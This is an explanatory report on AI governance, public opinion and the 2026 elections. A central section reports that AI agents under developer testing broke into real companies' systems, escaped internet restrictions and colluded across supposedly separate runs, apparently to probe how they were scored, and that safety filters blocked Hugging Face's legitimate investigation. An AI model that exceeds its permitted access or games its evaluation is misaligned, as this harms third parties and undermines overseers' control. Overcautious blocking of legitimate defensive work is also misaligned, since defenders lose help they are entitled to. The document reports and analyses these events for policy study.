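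Altman testified at the first of six Senate Judiciary hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people testified for a total of 15 hours, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, also held nine closed forums for senators with executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights groups. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. According to Roll Call's *Europe's approach to regulate AI seen as too hasty for US* (2023), Schumer said Congress would have to put such commitments into law, but Congress never did. In May 2024 he and three other senators published a "roadmap" that recommended spending $32 billion a year on AI research and left the details of any regulation to committees.

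On October 30, 2023, Biden issued an executive order on AI without waiting for Congress to legislate. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make companies report their safety tests of very large models to the government, and it gave federal agencies dozens of tasks. Two days later Britain opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China, the European Union and 26 other countries signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test new models.

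### The European Union's unfinished law

The clearest case of a ready proposal was in the European Union, where the European Commission had published its draft AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's launch. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk and set strict duties for uses such as hiring or policing. This approach suited software with one purpose but not ChatGPT, which people could use for almost anything.

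The bill was still under negotiation, so legislators could amend it. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for developers of general-purpose models, including labeling AI-generated content and publishing summaries of the copyrighted material used in training. That autumn France, Germany and Italy, which wanted to protect their own AI companies, argued for voluntary codes instead. In December negotiators agreed on binding rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful. The Act came into force in August 2024.

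This closely resembles the history of the Oil Pollution Act, in which legislators had also spent years on a text before a sudden event changed some of its terms. But the EU would very probably have passed an AI law anyway, so ChatGPT mainly affected what the law covered.

### The reversal

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Developers who spent over $100 million training a model would have had to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and the state could have sued those who didn't. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress, who said the subject belonged to the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were being used for something dangerous.

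The Republican platform that summer had promised to repeal Biden's order, and Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (quoted in The Conference Board's *Future of AI Policy Insights from Stakeholder Input*). Because the order didn't need Congress's approval, Biden had been able to act quickly and Trump was able to revoke it on his own.

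The summits also changed. The one in Paris in February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and Vice President JD Vance said there, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at a British think tank, contrasts Paris with Bletchley to show how far interest had fallen, and suggests several possible causes, including new governments, competing priorities and a stronger sense of international competition. The two testing institutes survived, but both governments removed "safety" from the institutes' names.

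State laws proved harder to reverse. In the spring of 2025 House Republicans tried to impose a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. That September, exactly a year after his veto, Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York and Illinois later passed similar legislation, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. But binding laws can still be changed. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites Colorado's repeal and replacement of its AI statute and a 2026 regulation that postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses.

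### Concern rose once and then stayed level

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for 2021 to 2025.

| Pew surveys | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% |
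| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| Had heard "a lot" about AI | – | 26% | 33% | 40% | 47% |

According to America's New Majority Project's *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise*, Pew took the 2022 reading in December, so ChatGPT was already out. Concern therefore rose in the following months, when GPT-4, the open letters and the hearings were also in the news, and the polls cannot separate their effects from ChatGPT's. After 2023 many more people heard a lot about AI, but the share who were mainly concerned did not grow, and it was still 52% in June 2026, according to SSRS's *Young adults concerned about AI*.

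Most people also had different worries from the scientists who signed the letters. In 2025, 57% of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high. When Kennedy and colleagues asked them why, the most common answer was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships.

Salience remained very low. When pollsters asked Americans in December 2025 to name up to five problems for the government to work on, AI was not among the answers listed in AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), which included some that only 3% or 4% of people gave. In a poll by the magazine The Argument, 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, and a quarter thought humanity could go extinct but did not rank AI as important. Even in 2026, Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows no more than 1% of Americans naming advances in computers or technology in any month from March to September.

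Low figures are normal for open-ended survey questions. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* found answers so scattered that only 6% to 7.5% of people mentioned inflation, the most common term. But mentions of AI did not jump after ChatGPT's release the way mentions of guns did after the Parkland shooting.

### Attention from elites

Most of the people who acted in 2023 were scientists, executives, officials and senators. In Sweden, too, academics led the debate on AI, while politicians were fairly quiet. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) reports this as a preliminary finding from opinion articles in leading newspapers. Signing an open letter takes a minute, and hardly any of the signers went on to join an organization. Protests for a pause in AI development usually drew dozens of people, while the nuclear freeze campaign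 had filled Central Park.

The main exception was in Hollywood, where about 11,500 film and television writers went on strike in May 2023 and actors joined them in July. Pay was the larger issue, but both unions also wanted limits on AI and won some in their contracts. The unions already had the kind of resources that Walsh thought people need to act on a grievance, including members, strike funds and an employer to bargain with, and they could say exactly whose work was at risk.

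Congress also acted where the victims were easy to identify. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Teenage girls whose classmates had made such fakes of them campaigned for it, and only two members of the House voted against it.

On the broader risks, a survey by Gallup and a technology policy group found majority support for government regulation of AI and for independent testing. But senators had nothing to lose by doing nothing, because so few people would base their vote on the issue. They also had no bill that most of them had agreed on, whereas the White House could draw on guidelines that its agencies had been writing since before the launch. In Congress, what Herweg calls an agenda window opened in 2023, but members were still discussing what the problem was when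 interest began to fade. A bipartisan House task force published its report only in December 2024, and the R Street Institute complained in *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) that the report "often spoke in broad generalities". The institute expected AI bills to run into disputes over liability and over whether federal law should override state law, as a national privacy law had. The oil spill bill had stalled over the same questions.

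A ready bill might not have been enough, since Republicans controlled the House from January 2023 and many of them disliked the European approach. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said in 2023 that the approach would require "a permission slip from the government to use AI". At a hearing in May 2025, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the idea that any regulation would kill young companies "a false choice", according to Kiowa County Press' *European Union AI regulation both model and warning US lawmakers, experts say*.

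Whittlestone advised people who work on AI safety to use the quiet period to write proposals for the next surge of interest, which she thought might follow a high-profile failure or a stunning new capability. State legislatures did some of this work. The draft federal law that Obernolte and Trahan jointly published in June 2026 was based largely on the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

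## The AI agent break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI model that carries out a long task on its own, choosing each step as it goes. Nobody had told these agents to attack a real company. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google admitted to similar break-ins during tests. The Hugging Face attack was arguably the kind of event Whittlestone had thought might revive interest in AI safety. No event so far has come closer to a focusing event about loss of control, the danger that AI systems will act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who will be unable to stop them.

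### What happened and when the public found out

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The agents were supposed to work separately, but roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

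OpenAI first said the agents had been looking for the answers to the test. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at the company. They concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*.

The public first heard of the attack on July 16, from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company reported that the intruder had accessed some internal data and several of its services' credentials, but said it had found no sign of tampering with its public models and data. It knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that the agents were its own.

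That admission led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own past test runs. It found that its Claude models had broken into three organizations, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* dates the earliest break-ins to April. Anthropic published its findings on July 30 and reported a fourth incident in September.

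Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May during tests run by Irregular, an outside firm. In one case, Gemini was supposed to retrieve information from a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one, and it guessed a password to the real company's service. Irregular told the developers in late July. Google confirmed the break-ins publicly on September 18, after a newspaper had reported them, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Meta had disclosed a breach during Irregular's tests by late August. In Australia, access to a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, also became the subject of a hearing.

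| Developer | Break-ins | Developer learned of them | Public learned of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 11–13 | By July 20 | July 16 (the attack), July 21 (OpenAI's role) |
| Anthropic | From April | Late July | July 30 |
| Google | May | Late July | September 18 |

### How well the break-ins fit Birkland's definition

The Hugging Face attack fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than the launch of ChatGPT did. It is weakest on harm and a definable community of victims, the two criteria that give people a reason to organize.

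For nearly everyone outside OpenAI, the attack was sudden in Birkland's sense, because they could not have predicted its time and place, even though Hugging Face wrote that the industry had been forecasting attacks like it. OpenAI had more notice. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. Axios reported these details in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), based on OpenAI's own technical report.

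The rarity of these attacks is harder to judge. In July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the attack as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. By mid-September, four developers had disclosed break-ins. Several of these had happened in the spring, but because the disclosures came close together, a newspaper reader might have concluded that such attacks were spreading.

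Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that counts of AI incidents are hard to interpret because they depend on how often the systems cause harm, how widely people use them, and how likely anyone is to notice and report a case. Researchers can calculate a rate for self-driving cars because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions and miles driven, but nobody can do this for break-ins by AI agents. Anthropic found three cases in more than 141,000 runs, which suggests that break-ins were very rare in its tests, at least among those its search could detect. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried at a Senate hearing that companies might never report many such cases.

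The harm was small. The agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, but nobody was hurt, so the attack meets the criterion of harm mainly as a near miss. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, told senators, "These are our warning shots." Google emphasized that Gemini had stopped by itself in all three cases. It considered this a sign that its safety checks had worked and saw no need to tell the public, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Defenders of the nuclear industry made much the same argument about the reactor that shut down at Three Mile Island.

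The harm was also much harder to picture than an oil-covered bird. To understand the Hugging Face attack, a reader has to know what an agent is, why a company would train one to hack, and how the agents' work was scored, and even then the attack sounds like cheating in an exam.

There were few victims, and most said little in public. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reports that two of the three organizations Claude broke into had not noticed. Hugging Face, the best-known victim, did not campaign against OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The two companies investigated the attack together.

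Hugging Face's main complaint on July 16 was that safety filters on leading companies' AI models had blocked its requests to analyze the attack, because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. It had to use a freely available model that it could run on its own machines. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safety measures, but it shows that one attack can support opposite lessons. Some people concluded that AI companies need stricter rules, and others that the people defending computer systems need fewer restrictions.

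The break-ins mostly meet Birkland's last criterion if it is read literally, since most senators probably heard of the Hugging Face attack when everybody else did. But the companies largely controlled the timing. Google confirmed its break-ins about seven weeks after learning of them. OpenAI admitted its role quickly but did not publish its detailed account until August 26. Anthropic published soon after finding its cases, and the delay occurred because nobody had looked for them earlier.

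### Responses before the elections

Some government actions that looked like responses to the break-ins were already under way. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary system that would give the government early access to the most advanced models. Two days later, a House subcommittee held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Obernolte and Trahan published their draft law, the FRONTIER Act, in June. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers on September 30, but the inquiry had reportedly begun before OpenAI's disclosure in July.

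The companies acted first. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its next model, Astra, which it began releasing on September 3. It paused training of its latest models later that month, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. These pauses probably cost OpenAI a good deal, but no law required them and OpenAI could decide when to end them.

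On July 31, dozens of advocacy groups and academics asked Congress to investigate what they called "a historic inflection point" for AI. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* noted that many of the groups were progressive and that Republicans controlled both chambers. The timing was also worse than after the Parkland shooting, because the House had left for the summer.

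Members of Congress nonetheless began attaching their proposals to the attack, as Kingdon would have expected. Obernolte used it to argue for more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models. Trahan used it, along with Anthropic's disclosure, to argue for the FRONTIER Act. After the attack, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill requiring developers to build a "kill switch" that could shut down a model quickly, but Lieu's press release also cited the administration's recent use of export controls against two Anthropic models. The attack probably helped all three proposals without being the origin of any.

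The first official investigations came in late summer. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. On September 9, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chaired a Senate subcommittee on disasters, opened an inquiry. He accused OpenAI of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue. MeriTalk notes that the METR researchers had not examined when OpenAI learned of the misbehavior, but OpenAI's account of the June 27 alert gives the accusation considerable support.

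A resignation may have influenced senior senators more than the break-ins did. In early September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit over fears that AI was getting out of control. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was then negotiating an AI safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites anonymous people close to the talks who said the resignation was the main reason for the bill. This may be because a resignation is easier to explain than what 700 agents did to a server, though it might have received less attention without the break-ins.

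On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. As in 2023, some of the companies responsible for the danger were publicizing it. This time others in the industry openly disagreed, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Trump also rejected limits and said he was more concerned about losing the American lead over China.

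By then Congress had little time to legislate. On September 15, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported no consensus among members. The next day, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the window to act before the November elections was "essentially shut".

On September 29, Trump signed the White House accord on AI with the heads of six companies: Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang and Sundar Pichai of Google. The accord is voluntary and relies largely on internal and outside auditors to check the companies' safety work. In this respect it resembles the body that electric utilities founded after Three Mile Island. The accord left open the possibility of later regulation.

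The same day, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California. It asked the court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computers without permission, and did not ask for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The group was suing over an attack on somebody else, whereas fishermen and property owners can sue for their own losses after an oil spill.

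Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on September 30. He had invited Altman, who declined. Hawley argued that AI companies should pay for damage their systems cause: "if you break it, you pay for it." Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, suggested strict liability, meaning liability regardless of fault, when an agent kills or injures someone or damages critical infrastructure. Other witnesses wanted independent testing and better monitoring.

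The senators disagreed mainly about China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, had similar worries. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that heavily restricts the internet would let AI agents operate without controls. The argument that China would not pause works as issue containment even when those who make it accept everything the witnesses say about the danger, because it turns a question about safety into one about national rivalry.

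### What officials have done since November

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The party takes control in January 2027, so most of what has happened since the elections is preparation.

In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members so far. It plans to work on bills, find out quickly what went wrong when an AI system malfunctions, and advise Congress on how to respond. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that Democratic committee leaders have also asked five AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. This is only a request, but it addresses a problem that the break-ins made obvious,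 since Google had waited seven weeks to report.

Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more reporting of incidents and to let states keep stricter laws, which the June draft would have overridden. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. The bill may therefore lose its Republican co-author over whether federal law should override state law, the same dispute that held up the oil spill bill. The case for mandatory reporting predates the break-ins, since California already required large developers to report serious incidents, but the break-ins probably strengthened it.

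Other members want to go further or in different directions. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits before a model's release. Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. In early December, WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reported that legislators had not settled on which main ideas could become law. This looks like an early stage in Birkland's sequence, when proposals are still multiplying.

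Anthropic has given legislators its own draft legislation, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to the Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Cato, a libertarian research group, favors a clear threshold because it limits the government's power to shut down models that officials dislike. None of the known break-ins came near that threshold. A law built around it would address what such attacks might lead to, but would need separate rules for smaller incidents.

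Trump can veto any of these bills. If every member voted, Democrats would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. The nuclear freeze campaign had the same difficulty with Reagan, but Congress could write AI safety rules without first negotiating a treaty.

The AI measure with the best chance of passing before January concerns chip sales to China, not the break-ins. In the autumn, a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and suspected Chinese espionage increased support for stricter limits on these sales. House leaders of both parties wanted to add such limits to the defense bill that Congress passes every year. Several drafts already existed, and legislators could sound tough on China by supporting them. Bills about loss of control had none of these advantages in September.

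State governments may move faster than Congress. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30. But many of the winning candidates had promised action on data centers and surveillance rather than on runaway agents, and the main state safety laws, in California, New York and Illinois, all predate the Hugging Face attack.

### Opinion before and after

The break-ins do not seem to have made many more Americans afraid of losing control of AI. In October 2026, Reuters/Ipsos found that 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control and endanger humankind, about the same as in August 2025. The comparison is imperfect because the later figure is for voters, while the earlier poll interviewed 4,446 adults, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025). Concern could also have fallen in early 2026 and recovered after July. But a large increase would probably have shown up in the polls.

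Two September polls found widespread worry about AI, though neither can show how much of it the break-ins caused. A CBS News/YouGov poll on September 16–18 found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use AI to harm others. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). More Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%) said "too fast", but large majorities of both wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

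Salience barely changed. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem stayed at 1% or less through September, far below the peaks for guns and Ebola. AI and data centers together mattered a lot to many voters in November, but that doesn't show that the break-ins did.

The break-ins may have changed so little partly because they confirmed what most people already believed. *The Day After* may have left support for a nuclear freeze unchanged for the same reason. Someone who has long thought that AI could get out of control need not change her answer to a pollster when it briefly does at a company she has never heard of.

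The AP-NORC poll suggests another reason, which is that many worried voters saw no party to reward or punish. Asked which party would do a better job of handling AI, 23% of adults chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% said that neither could be trusted. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), one respondent, a Minnesota truck driver named Ron Theusch, compared AI to the film *Terminator* and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He expressed the lack of political efficacy that Fiske found in people who feared nuclear war and did nothing about it.

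There has been little sign of mass mobilization. When the New York City Council held a hearing on AI safety in October, a photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) showed "a small group of people" with signs outside City Hall. Most of the response came from established organizations, which wrote to Congress, sued OpenAI and testified. The response was much smaller than the one to Three Mile Island, where residents near the plant founded several groups of their own.

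In early December, a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, modeled on the nuclear freeze and costing at least $1 million, to halt all development of the most advanced AI. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, thinks a halt would give Congress time to write good laws, and he expects support for unrestricted development to collapse suddenly. This demand may win less support than Forsberg's, which applied to the Soviet Union as well. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, very few Americans want to stop AI completely, though many want to slow it down, and most think the United States has to develop it faster than China does.

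## Data centers, jobs and the 2026 US elections

The AI agent break-ins led to few protests, but in the same year people across the United States organized against data centers, the warehouses of computers that companies use to train and run AI models. By late August this opposition had changed the midterm campaign and led President Trump to defend the industry, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026).

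### Local opposition

Residents complain mainly about electricity, water and jobs. A large data center can use as much power as a city, and its neighbors fear that the utility will raise everybody's rates to pay for new plants and lines. Many data centers also use water for cooling, and they employ few people once built. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that these concerns are common to both parties and that public opinion has swung from cautiously optimistic to largely negative. In Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing*, 63% of voters opposed data centers in or near their community, up 21 points from an earlier poll, and 27% supported them. Opposition was lower in an August Politico poll that asked about a data center within three miles of the respondent's home, with 41% opposed, 24% in favor and about a third taking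 neither side.

Local opposition to data centers began well before the election year. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this opposition, counted 142 groups in 24 states by March 2025. It estimated that opponents had blocked projects worth $18 billion and delayed others worth $46 billion. A blocked project can still be revived. In August 2025, Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the site of a proposed large data center. Annexation would have given the project city water, and the developer then planned to build there without it.

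By 2026 states were acting too. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the country's first statewide moratorium on AI data centers, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*, which called for a national moratorium. Texas paused grid approvals for new projects. In May, people demonstrated at the Utah State Capitol against a data center called Stratos.

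Local politicians have lost their jobs over data centers. In one town, five council members voted for a project. Two of them were up for re-election in 2026, and both lost their primaries. Residents then forced a recall election for a third, and 68% of voters chose to remove him on September 1.

### Why people can organize against a building

Unlike the break-ins, a proposed data center affects a definable community. The people who object to it live near each other, and many already know each other from school or church. If 300 people in one county are angry enough to spend an evening on the subject, they can fill a hearing room and perhaps decide a council election, where few people vote. If 300 people worried about losing control of AI were spread evenly over the country, there would be fewer than one for each of the 435 House districts.

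Residents also know who will decide and when, because a council has a handful of members who live locally and must vote on a published date. Residents therefore have more reason than people worried about the plans of an AI company in San Francisco to believe they can influence the decision, a belief Fiske found in antinuclear activists. Each victory also gives people in the next county a reason to try, much as the freeze campaign's first town votes did.

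The rules also favor opponents. A developer usually needs a permit, and often new zoning and a grid connection, so delay hurts the developer. In Congress, however, AI companies benefit from delay because they can keep training more powerful models until a law stops them. Oil industry lobbyists relied on the same advantage after oil spills.

Many neighbors of a proposed data center first hear of it when the developer applies for a permit, so the proposal can resemble what Walsh called a suddenly imposed grievance. It is not a focusing event, because a company plans it in advance and it has not yet harmed anyone. Birkland thought events have less effect when they are common, but the frequency of data center proposals probably helped mobilization, because each new one gave another group of residents a reason to organize. These local disputes became a national issue without any disaster.

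The first signs that data centers might influence elections came in November 2025. Goldman (2025) pointed to such signs in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*. In Georgia, two Democrats defeated Republican members of the commission that regulates electricity rates. Voters there could punish the officials responsible for their bills without changing their minds about the president or Congress.

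### How much AI counted in November 2026

In October 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote. AI ranked eleventh, with 44% calling it very important, about the same share as for gun policy (45%) and abortion (46%) but far below the economy (84%). AI ranked ninth among supporters of Democratic candidates (54%) and twelfth among supporters of Republican candidates (34%).

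Pew also asked about politicians who support building data centers nearby. Among all voters, 61% disliked such politicians and 8% liked them. Even among supporters of Republican candidates, 44% disliked them and 14% liked them, while 42% didn't care either way. This question measures how unpopular the position is, rather than how much the issue matters to voters, as the AI question did. Data centers were not among the 16 issues, so Pew's results cannot show how many people would base their vote on them.

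The national exit poll asked about AI and data centers together. The research firm SSRS ran it for a group of media companies, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*. CNN reported that 23% of voters called "AI and data centers" crucial to their vote. In total, 56% called them either crucial or a major factor, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

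Because the question combined AI and data centers, the results can't show which of them these voters had in mind. If 23 of every 100 voters call "AI and data centers" crucial, all 23 might be angry about their electricity bills and have no view on AI, or all 23 might fear superintelligence and live nowhere near a data center. Some could even want more data centers, because the question measures how much the subject matters to voters, not their position on it. The media companies also described the subject inconsistently. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) calls it "AI data centers", which suggests that the question was only about the buildings.

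The more an issue has to compete with others, the lower its figure tends to be:

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| "AI and data centers" were crucial or a major factor (exit poll) | 56% |
| AI was very important to their vote (Pew) | 44% |
| "AI and data centers" were crucial (exit poll) | 23% |
| Technology was the country's most important problem (Gallup, through September) | 1% or less |

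The 56% is also less impressive next to the exit poll's other results. Nearly nine in ten voters called the cost of living crucial or a major factor, and roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major factor. When asked to pick the most important issue from a list, voters most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy (CBS News, 2026).

Journalists and advocates have nonetheless given the data center issue some credit for the Democratic victories. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks it helped shape key races. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, point to Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governorship, and Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio. Both campaigned heavily on data centers, as did winning House candidates in Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. In a Hart Research exit poll published by the advocacy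 group Climate Power, Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026).

A party can have the more popular position on an issue without gaining many votes from it. CBS News found that most people who opposed a data center in their community voted for Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed one, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. Similarly, Californians passed the nuclear freeze in 1982 but elected a senator who opposed it.

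Another CBS News (2026) analysis attributes the Democratic victory to the economy and Trump's unpopularity. Voters thought that his tariffs had hurt the economy and that he was wrong to attack Iran. His approval rating was 38%. Democrats would probably have won many of the same races even if nobody had mentioned AI.

Data centers may still have decided some close races, but their effect would be hard to separate from the effect of prices, because a voter angry about her electricity bill is voting on both. This overlap is probably also why candidates found the issue so useful, since they could blame part of the cost of living on a particular building and the company that owned it.

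### The AI industry's money

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the same elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants one national set of light rules, started in August 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported that it was modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. The plan was to reward allies in both parties and punish a few opponents severely enough that other politicians would take notice. On the other side was Public First, which wants stricter regulation. Its affiliate, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026).

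The totals below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Manhattan primary | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Bores |

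Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because many of its candidates had safe seats and little record on AI. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost. In the spring it helped Laurie Buckhout win a Republican primary in North Carolina (Fox News, *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*), but she lost in November. Its network also spent $4 million to $5 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points.

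The June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan mattered more to both sides than any other contest. Leading the Future chose Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's AI safety law, as its first major target. He lost, although Public First spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future. The result shows that the industry could help defeat a legislator who regulated it, which may make other legislators more cautious. It does not show that Manhattan Democrats disliked his law, since many other things affect a primary.

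After the primaries, both networks largely withdrew. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to HR NEWS' summary of The Intercept's analysis of federal filings. The Intercept's reporter and Leading the Future gave different explanations, which could both be true. The reporter thought the networks pulled back when they realized how unpopular data centers and AI were. Leading the Future said money does more in primaries, where it can make a candidate known and influence the candidate's views on AI, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

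Leading the Future had donors but, unlike the National Rifle Association, no large membership that would vote on its issue or show up angry at a hearing to support a data center. It could still influence a primary by attacking a candidate on any subject.

### Which messages move people

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which AI risks would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (human extinction caused by AI).

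Each respondent answered 15 questions that each showed four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages. In the simplest form of scoring, a message that 40 of 100 people pick as best and 15 pick as worst scores 25, and one picked equally often as best and worst scores zero.

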